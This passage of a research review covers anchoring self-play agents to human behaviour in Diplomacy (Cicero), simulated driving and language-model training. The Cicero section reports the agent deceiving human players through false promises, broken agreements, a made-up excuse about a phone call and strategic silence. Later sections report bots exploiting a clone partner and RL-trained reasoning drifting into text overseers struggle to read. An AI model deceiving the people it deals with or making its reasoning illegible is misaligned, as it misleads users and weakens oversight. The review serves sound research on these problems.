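No published test removed the human anchor from Cicero, so the best evidence for the anchor comes from Diplomacy without messages, where DNVI and DORA drifted from human play. Brown and colleagues did test Cicero without some of its other parts, placing one agent in games with six clones that could send and read messages, or with six copies of Cicero.

| Single agent | Among six clones | Among six Ciceros |
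|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, values learned from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero, neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Diplodocus-High | 11.3% | – |
| Clone | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Self-play added about 6 points in both settings because it gave Cicero better estimates of how good each position was. Diplodocus-High had come first in a tournament with people in the version without messages, but it scored below average among clones that negotiated, so skill at that version was not enough.

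The clones, however, were poor stand-ins for people. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its score among them rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Removing the nonsense filters also raised the score slightly, to 35.8%. People who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, and the clones had learned this association without learning its cause, so they cooperated with any agent that talked a lot. Among copies of Cicero, sending more messages raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%.

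### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". It bases its messages on the orders it intends to play at that moment, not on a false plan. Markus Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that the reason is strategic, since players who catch a lie are less likely to trust the liar again.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and called the agent "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions.

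In the main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone entered it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany attacking England together. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

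In December 2022, the Meta team wrote on Reddit, under the name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero may change its planned moves after discussing them but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. The design supports part of this defence, because Cicero replans after every message, so a promise can match its plan when it is sent and be out of date a minute later. This could explain the agreements with England and Russia.

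Park and colleagues reply that a change of plan can't explain the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. Another feature of the design might explain it, since the planner chooses orders only for the current turn and a model that imitates people fills in the intent for later turns. A promise about how France would respond to a future invasion may therefore not have matched any plan. In that case, Cicero was imitating what allies say rather than calculating a lie, but the promise still misled England.

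Imitation probably also explains why Cicero, after a ten-minute outage, told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to the supplement, the language model made up details about personal life because people discuss such things during games. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this.

According to the supplement, the researchers used a "truthful" subset of the data to train the model that labelled each human message with the orders it implied. They made this subset by removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. The language model learned from nearly all the messages, including the lies. Park and colleagues mention only that Meta trained Cicero on a truthful subset, and treat its behaviour as a failure of that effort. Intents also controlled the language model imperfectly. Experts judged that 93% of its unfiltered messages were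 consistent with the plan, and the filter for contradictions caught only 65% of the contradictions in a small test.

Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. According to Zijlstra, when it planned to betray a player, the filters rejected every honest message as too damaging to its plan, so Cicero stopped writing. On the next turn, it often claimed not to have seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from human games, where people often use it after a silence. The excuse worked well if Cicero used it only once with the same player. Many players forgave the move and kept cooperating.

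Being human-like is therefore different from being honest. The false excuse is a human convention, and Cicero benefited from it because people recognised and accepted it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies systems by what they cause others to accept, not by what their developers intended. It counts Cicero as deceptive because the game rewards hiding hostile plans and Cicero's filters hid them. Meta's description better fits how Cicero chose what to say about its current orders than what its partners ended up believing.

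### Games with people who knew

Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games with two to four people each and Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew they would face an AI. They entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and they marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. The researchers logged Cicero's intended orders for comparison.

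Cicero won 20 of the games. To measure persuasion, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if the recipient played a suggested move they had not originally planned. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a specific move and then did not play it.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
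| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, and broke specific commitments more often than it did. Yet they suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. These suspicions are weak evidence of deception, because people marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies and the recipients spotted only five. Players also lied to Cicero more often, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

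The rates of broken commitments are rough estimates. A program extracted the promised moves from the messages, but only about half the cases it flagged in a test sample were real, and it missed about 29% of the real ones. More importantly, it could not detect a false promise of an alliance, a misleading silence or an invented excuse. Cicero's low rate therefore supports Meta's claim that the agent usually kept to the specific moves it discussed, but does not contradict Park and colleagues' examples.

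Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that people became better at identifying Cicero during a game. Their average F-score, which combines the share of bots they found with the share of their accusations that were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But Cicero filled about four of the seven seats, so if the score measures bot detection, someone who accused every opponent would have scored about 0.8. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people could recognize Cicero from its messages.

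In another experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven could communicate. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres on average, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. They conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. The experiment is weaker evidence about games with people, where messages increased the number of supports that matched.

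### Language models without a separate planner

In more recent research, general-purpose language models choose the moves as well as write the messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduces software that lets any language model play the full game without special training, and finds that larger models play best. It also surveys earlier work, including Richelieu, a language-model agent that improves through self-play, and DipLLM, which uses a small amount of fine-tuning.

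To find out whether training on Diplomacy moves a model away from human play, researchers would have to measure the same model before and after training, as Bakhtin and colleagues did when they tracked DNVI's accuracy on human games. Tests of models with no such training can't show this. Accuracy on moves would also miss changes in how a model negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) offers a way to look for those changes. It uses a language model to label the tactics in each message, compares the tactics of people and language models, and examines which tactics are associated with success in the game.

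Measuring deception is harder without a separate planner. Researchers could log the orders Cicero intended when it wrote a message, but a general-purpose model may not choose its orders until it submits them. Researchers could ask the model for its planned orders before each negotiation, as Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people. Messages that conflicted with those plans would suggest deception, but if the messages matched the plans and only the final orders differed, the model could also have changed its mind.

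## Driving: thirty minutes of human data against drift

Driving resembles Diplomacy more than Go because drivers have different destinations, but nobody gains from a crash and they all rely on one another to behave in familiar ways. Two cars that meet at a narrow gap can pass safely in either order if both drivers expect the same one. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Copies of the agent would learn to cope with this, but human drivers would not expect it.

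### The first anchored drivers

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the human anchor used in games to simulated traffic. They cloned the driving of the recording car in 200 nine-second scenes, 30 minutes in total, published by Waymo, a driverless-car company. They then trained agents by self-play with a penalty for driving differently from the clone.

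To test coordination, Cornelisse and Vinitsky replaced one recorded vehicle with an agent and moved all the others along their recorded paths. On new scenes, self-play agents collided in 27.3% of these trials and anchored agents in 14.7%. When copies of the same agent controlled every vehicle, the rates were much closer, at 8.9% and 6.4%. The anchored agents kept more distance from other vehicles, which copies may not need because they can predict each other. But with recorded traffic, the anchored agents left the road in 9.3% of trials, compared with 7.0% for self-play agents. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that the anchored agents had picked up some of the clone's mistakes.

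### A small anchor and 20 billion steps

The 2024 simulator was slow, so those agents trained for only 140 million steps. Two years later, Cornelisse and colleagues had a simulator almost 200 times faster and could test how much human data an anchor needs. Their agents earn +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. The reward does not depend on lanes, speed or giving way, so any human habits that self-play does not produce have to come from the anchor.

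The team trained four clones on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. Each clone then served as the fixed anchor τ for an agent π that started from random play. Training maximises

J(π) − λ · E[ KL( τ(·|o) ‖ π(·|o) ) ],

where J is the usual self-play objective, λ is 0.075, and the average covers the situations o that the agent itself gets into. The anchor therefore influences the agent even in positions that no recorded driver reached, although the clone's predictions there may be poor. Each agent trained for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. With the 30-minute anchor, that is more than a million simulated steps for every recorded one.

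The researchers tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other road user was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The comparison is SMART, an imitation model. The last column comes from a separate test in which copies of the same agent controlled every vehicle.

| Method | Human driving imitated | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
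|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

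Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model that imitated 52 days of driving. The last three anchored agents have at-fault collision rates within the margin of error of each other, so more data made no clear difference.

The remaining collisions were also less violent. Among agents without an anchor, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. With an anchor, 2.0% did. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. (The paper also reports that the average fell from 2.10 to 1.78 metres per second, but its own breakdown by severity implies an average of at least 2.5 without the anchor.)

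### From rushing to yielding

In videos of the test scenes, the agents without an anchor drove very fast, cut in and threaded through narrow gaps. The anchored agents followed at a greater distance and yielded at intersections. They took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a drive, compared with 3.8 seconds for the others.

The agents rush partly because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. In this study, the value of arriving falls by 1% with each step of a tenth of a second. At the start of a drive, arriving after 3.8 seconds is worth 0.68 points, and arriving after 6.4 seconds is worth 0.53. People want to arrive on time, but they rarely try to save every tenth of a second.

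The anchor also brought agents closer to the recorded drivers' positions. Without it, agents were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded position along the route, but only 2.4 metres to the side of the recorded path. They followed roughly the right path but were further off in timing. The anchor reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

Waymo's realism score compares the statistics of simulated and recorded traffic. Agents without an anchor scored 0.680, agents with the 30-minute anchor scored 0.725, and SMART scored 0.755. Larger anchors did not raise the score.

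Both studies also found that the KL divergence from the clone kept growing in self-play without an anchor, even after the agents had learned to drive well. This differs from DNVI's drift in Diplomacy because these agents started from random play and had no human habits to lose. Part of the growth may come from the agents becoming more certain of their choices, which raises the divergence in the human-to-agent direction used here.

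### Recordings that do not react

The recorded drivers can't brake or swerve to avoid the agent. With the 10-minute anchor, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% because collisions that were not the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. With the 30-minute anchor, collisions that were not the agent's fault rose to 1.3%. A slower, more hesitant car probably gets in the way of the recorded cars more often. Real drivers might have braked, so the test does not show whether these collisions would happen on a road.

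The 30-minute anchor made the agent less likely to drive into others but more likely to leave the road. The two rates add up to 3.4%, about the same as the 3.3% without an anchor, and failures did not become rarer overall until the clone had more data. Some of the off-road cases may come from the recordings. When the team replayed the human driving in the simulator, rounded to the actions available to the agents, it left the road 1.2% of the time.

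An agent can also do well in this test without learning to drive like a person. Agents trained directly among recorded vehicles caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes. When they drove among copies of themselves, they caused collisions in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes, more than the anchored agents did, probably because they had never encountered traffic that responded to them.

The researchers did a harder test on the 200 scenes where the recorded paths crossed most often. They also ran these scenes with reactive traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car speed up or brake to keep a safe gap. The table shows at-fault collisions.

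| Method | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchored, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchored, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchored, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, 52 days | 2.7% | – |

With recorded traffic, the anchor still roughly halved the rate, but the 30-minute agent's lead over SMART almost disappeared. With reactive traffic, the anchor's benefit was smaller and less consistent, and each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Programmed traffic is a poor substitute for people, and neither study tested its agents with live human drivers.

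### Writing the conventions by hand

Developers can instead write the habits they want into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their agent trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, without human data. Its reward has nine terms, including ones for staying in lane, obeying red lights and avoiding harsh acceleration.

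The weights on most of these terms vary randomly between simulated drivers. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers are also temporarily blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake without warning. An agent trained in such traffic can't rely on its copies to cooperate, so the variety guards against private conventions, much as Other-Play's relabelling does in Hanabi.

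GIGAFLOW's agent beat the previous best results on three simulated driving benchmarks, but the other vehicles in them mostly followed programmed rules, so high scores there are weak evidence of coordination with people. When copies of the agent controlled all the traffic, with settings chosen for safety, they averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. On the 2023 version of Waymo's realism score, the agent scored 0.62, the best imitation model listed scored 0.66, and recorded human driving scores 0.72. These figures are not comparable with the later scores of 0.680 to 0.755. The agent fell furthest behind the best imitation model on speed, as might be expected from an agent that discounts later rewards.

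Hand-written rewards need careful design because each term can have side effects. The GIGAFLOW team limited red lights to 10 seconds in training, since an agent that discounts the future might otherwise accept the penalty for running a long red light. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) used a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalised agents for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some agents drove around it through the oncoming lane.

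They also tested 63 encounters in which a car on a side road should give way to one on a main road. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies had found a reliable way to avoid each other that ignored the human rule, much like a private code in Hanabi. At crosswalks, the agents stopped for only 39% of waiting pedestrians.

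The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less training, so these failures don't show that hand-written rewards can't work. But Sisask and colleagues left out a reward for yielding partly because they had not found a general way for a program to detect it. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data. A clone can learn it without a definition if the recordings contain enough examples.

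### A larger anchor

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger imitation model as the anchor. The model had about 3.2 million parameters, compared with the agent's 65,000, and received the whole scene as input, while the agent received only its surroundings. They trained the agent for a billion steps and measured divergence from the agent to the model, as piKL does.

The agent's realism score rose from 0.710 without an anchor to 0.741 with it. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but the agent ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which matters to developers who need traffic for large simulations.

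The team also tried a reward for choosing actions that the model considers likely. The KL divergence contains this reward and adds another term:

−KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln τ(a) + H(π),

where H(π), the entropy, is higher when the agent varies its actions more. Without the entropy term, an agent does best by always choosing the most common human action. In their tests, adding the likelihood reward alone to the basic reward left realism at about 0.69, while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73.

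A weaker model was almost as good an anchor. One with only 300,000 parameters scored 0.636, but an agent anchored to it scored 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of their clones kept realism from rising above 0.725. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the smaller model's result, or with their own finding that clones trained on more data drove much better but did not make the agents more realistic.

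The realism score may be part of the problem. Chang and colleagues describe an agent that lost points for legally driving straight where the recorded car had turned into a parking lot. Agents can also gain points by reproducing collisions that appear in the recordings only because of sensor errors.

*TerraZero* (2026), which trains drivers by self-play without demonstrations, argues that a large anchor requires developers to maintain a separate model, and that either kind of anchor ties agents to recorded driving instead of letting them explore beyond it. But the anchored agents performed much better than the clones they were anchored to, so anchoring still left them room to learn.

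### Why so little data may be enough

In recorded traffic, the clone trained on 30 minutes of driving finished only 37% of drives without a collision or leaving the road, compared with 97% for the agent anchored to it. The agent therefore got most of its skill from self-play, and the clone mainly showed which of many workable ways of driving people prefer. As in the A/B game, a small push toward human behavior can decide between options that earn nearly the same reward.

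Driving may also suit small datasets. Speed, spacing and lane position matter at almost every moment, and 30 minutes contain about 18,000 recorded steps. Small errors also matter less than in a card game. This clone predicted the exact recorded action only 36% of the time, but came within five small increments 87% of the time. A Hanabi hint can't be almost right in this way, and some Hanabi conventions are rare. Agents trained by self-play anchored to a clone still coordinated poorly with human proxies when the clone was trained on 1,000 two-player Hanabi games. Rare driving conventions might need more data too, and a test on ordinary scenes could easily miss them.

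SMART's at-fault rate fell from 12.5% to 1.6% as its data grew from 30 minutes to 52 days. This is evidence against another possibility, that the recordings are so alike that a few contain nearly everything.

The 30-minute figure also counts only the driving that the clone imitated. Self-play took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, totalling 125 hours. An agent trained with the same 30-minute anchor but in only 10 scenes caused collisions in 14% of tests. Maps and destinations are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they still contain information about where people drive.

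Cornelisse and colleagues don't know how reinforcement learning corrects the clone's mistakes, how badly a clone can drive and still be useful, or whether it matters how widely the clone spreads its probabilities. The mixed results of the 10-minute anchor suggest that a clone can drive too badly to be useful, but the researchers can't predict where that limit would lie for another task.

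## Language models: drift of wording and the penalty that limits it

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote, which makes it a behavioural clone of human writers. If developers then reward it for results, such as a favourable deal or a correct answer, its wording can move away from ordinary language. Researchers call this language drift. It appeared in small negotiation bots in 2017 and has since appeared in models trained to reason through hard problems.

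### Bots that haggled over books and hats

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained bots to divide a few books, hats and balls by chatting. Both players see the same items, but each has private values for them, and the full set is worth 10 points to each player. At the end, each player enters the agreed split. If the entries differ or the players give up, both score zero.

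The researchers first trained a model to imitate people in 5,808 negotiations. The model wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so they trained it further by having two copies negotiate with each other. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language because, as in Hanabi, two agents that learn together need to be understood only by each other.

Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one copy, so the learner had to write messages that a clone of human players could use. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one supervised update on the human negotiations. Some drift remained as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words people wrote. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86, meaning that the average human word became about 7% less likely under the model. By another measure, how highly the model ranked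 the real human reply among 2,083 candidates, it was as human-like as the clone. The researchers note that a rise in perplexity may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

They also tested a form of planning in which a bot simulates the rest of the conversation before choosing a message. The table shows average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Bot | Score with the clone | Score with people | Deals reached with people |
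|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Clone with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the bots' scores by 1.7 points with the clone but lowered them by 0.4 with people. The trained bots tended to repeat the same demand until their partner gave way. This worked on the clone, but people often walked away with nothing. Some bots also opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human data, messages that opened this way usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the clone rarely argued with them. Training with a frozen clone kept the bots' English readable, but they still learned to exploit its weaknesses, as the best-response agents in Diplomacy probably did. Cicero's developers later avoided both language drift and this kind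 of exploitation in its messages by training its language model only on human data.

### Human data first, and then again

In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared teaching agents a human language before self-play with teaching it afterward. In games where a speaker describes something and a listener has to identify it, agents that learned from human data first did better.

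A small version of one game shows why the order of training matters. There are ten words for ten shapes, and the training data covers only some of the words. If agents learn those words first, self-play assigns the remaining words to the remaining shapes, because using two words for one shape would leave another shape without a name. If self-play comes first, every word already has a meaning when the agents start learning from the data. That training corrects only the words in the data, so two words can end up naming the same shape, and the agents can no longer play the game properly.

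Starting with human data was not enough in a harder game, where the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener picked it out from ten. Agents that finished training on human data before starting self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Each round of self-play usually lowered the listener's performance with English descriptions, and the next round of training on human data more than made up the loss. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. DNVI, the Diplomacy agent that started from human play without an anchor, had a similar problem and also needed human data throughout training.

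### The same formula as piKL

Developers who train a language model on human preferences usually build a reward model first, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. They then train the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π₀ is the model at the start of this training, and β plays the role of λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the policy that does best on this objective. With β written out, it is

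π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

This is the piKL formula for a single player, with the starting model as the anchor and the reward in place of the estimated value. The penalty therefore preserves conventions in language models too. If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write a solution in plain English as in a mixture of languages, and both versions earn the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio however small β is.

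The two uses have different anchors. In the work by Jacob and colleagues, the anchor is a model trained to imitate people playing the same game. In language-model training, it is a general model of text that developers have often fine-tuned on example answers. Staying close to that model preserves its habits, which may differ from how people would handle the task.

A language model also often has no partner that learns alongside it. The reward model or answer checker stays fixed, so the model can't develop a private code with it. But a model that reasons in writing before answering also reads what it wrote. If only the final answer earns reward, how it writes and how it reads can change together, much as two copies did in the negotiation game.

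Some researchers use "self-play" for a different kind of language-model training. In a method called SPIN, a model learns to prefer expert-written answers to answers from its own previous version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that such methods are a form of imitation, so they pull a model towards the expert data. The paper also describes a penalty that, in each round, keeps the model close to its previous version instead of the original. If the reward stayed the same and every round reached its best policy, ten rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by ten.

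### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a moving anchor to train its reasoning models. The first of these, R1-Zero, started from a model trained to predict text, without the usual fine-tuning on example answers. DeepSeek suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, an argument the AlphaGo Zero team had made about human games. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, regardless of how the reasoning was worded.

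During 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" grew five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

Training did include a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. In the formula above, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a β of 0.001 would multiply the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by e¹⁰⁰⁰. DeepSeek's algorithm rescales rewards, so the coefficients are not exactly comparable. DeepSeek also replaced the anchor with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so that the model could explore further during long training. The run covered 26 such periods. Any odd wording that the model picked up in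 one period became part of the anchor for the next, and the penalty then helped to preserve it.

DeepSeek kept the same coefficient and replacement schedule in the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, the model it released for general use, but added human influence in other ways. Before that stage, it fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. To make these examples, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. As a result, R1 tends to use "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero more often used "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek says its own choices produced this style and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much.

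DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance in mathematics was about the same and performance in coding fell slightly. The reward only counts words in the target language, so reasoning written entirely in that language can earn the full reward and still be impossible to follow.

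### Training without an anchor

Other developers dropped the penalty altogether. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, presents an open training method without it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so restraining it is unnecessary. The resulting model scored 50% on the AIME, compared with 47% for a DeepSeek model built on the same starting network, and needed half as many training steps. The paper reports the effect of several other changes but not of removing the penalty, so these results don't show that removing it helped. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long outputs, also leaves the penalty out.

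DAPO still limits how much each update can change a token's probability, but the limit is relative to the model just before the update, so many small changes can add up. The developers noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. Their original loss function gave each response equal weight, which made the penalty for each bad token in a long response too small. They changed it to give every token equal weight, and training became more stable.

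### Reasoning that is hard to read

Sullivan and Koller (2026) collect examples of drifted wording from recent models in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. In a mild case, a Claude model writes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", meaning that only owners can merge. In a more extreme case, evaluators at METR found fragments such as "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. Developers read such text to check what a model is doing and why, and this becomes harder as the wording drifts.

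Text that people can't read may still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of their reasoning made models considerably less accurate. Sullivan and Koller are less sure that language mixing counts as drift, since bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence.

To find out when drift occurs, they trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained some copies to imitate the dataset's written solutions and others by reinforcement learning with DAPO, which rewarded only correct answers. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and training method.

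They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten different points and gave the first part, without the question, to three other language models, which had to predict the original model's final answer. A second test instead used copies of the same model trained the same way from other seeds. This resembles cross-play, since it tests whether models from separate runs can interpret each other's language. In the table, a negative legibility gap means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

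| Starting model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility gap, other models | Legibility gap, other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama's and Gemma's text became harder to read, and separate runs of each model also had more trouble reading each other's text. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave much the same result. Qwen did not drift, and its separate runs could follow each other's text much more easily.

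Sullivan and Koller think the difference depends on how new the task is. Before training, Qwen often solved the problem but then kept writing and answered more questions it had made up, so the automatic check read the wrong answer. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems, so they had to learn new behaviour, which may have brought new wording with it. This explanation rests on three models and one dataset, and the models differ in other ways too.

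The test also uses small models to judge legibility, and people might disagree with them. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some studies ask people whether they can follow the reasoning, while others ask a strong AI model. It warns that a strong reader may fill in missing steps without noticing, so reasoning that seems clear to that reader can confuse a weaker one.

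### Does drift have to increase with reward?

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems about drift, which they define as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer allows unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers don't get worse. Imitation allows only limited drift, because the model has to keep matching a fixed set of examples. These two results concern how much drift is possible, and they stress that a particular imitation run could drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

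The third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. The paper concludes that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning in exchange for more capable models. However, its measure of drift covers answers as well as wording and is taken in the human-to-model direction, so a model that reasoned in perfect English but never made the mistakes people make would count as infinitely far from human language.

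Most of that distance would be harmless. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and a model gets it wrong once in a million attempts. The divergence between their answers is only about 1.06 nats, but it grows without limit as the model's errors become rarer. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a model that kept human-like reasoning would have to follow wrong arguments with right answers, which would change what the words meant. But the model could instead write a correct argument that nobody had thought of, in language people could follow. The theorem does not rule this out, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

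### Evidence that reinforcement learning stays close

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forget when they learn a new task by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on success or failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested the language models on six benchmarks of skills they had before this training, such as general knowledge and following instructions.

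Models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task and kept nearly all of their older skills. Supervised models reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of their older skills, especially in mathematics.

The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever training method the researchers used, and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, changes in the network's weights or internal activations were much poorer predictors.

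To find out why reinforcement learning changed the model less, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two trained the model on its own responses and two on responses written in advance. One method of each kind also used wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own responses kept it closer to the starting model, and including wrong answers made little difference. Training a model on its own responses can only reinforce things it already does fairly often, while fixed examples can train it toward any behavior.

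Supervised training can be just as conservative with the right examples. In the image task, the researchers found the set of correct labels closest to what the network already did. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward finds the perfect policy closest to the starting model. That policy is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the starting model succeeds with probability p, its distance from the filtered version is ln(1/p). This is 0.7 nats for a question the model gets right half the time, 4.6 nats at 1% and 13.8 nats at one in a million. Even the closest solution to a hard problem can therefore be far from the starting model, which fits Sullivan and Koller's finding that drift appeared in the models that could rarely solve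 the task at first.

Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far a model moves from its starting point, while Sullivan and Koller are interested in how far it ends up from human language. Imitating written solutions can move a model far from its starting point and still leave its writing easy to read. The benchmarks of older skills would also fail to detect strange wording in a model's reasoning if its answers stayed correct.

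The proof assumes that the reward for each response stays the same throughout training. In self-play, rewards change because each agent's reward depends on partners or opponents that are also changing. The result therefore does not conflict with DNVI's drift from human play in Diplomacy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models of moderate size and say the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

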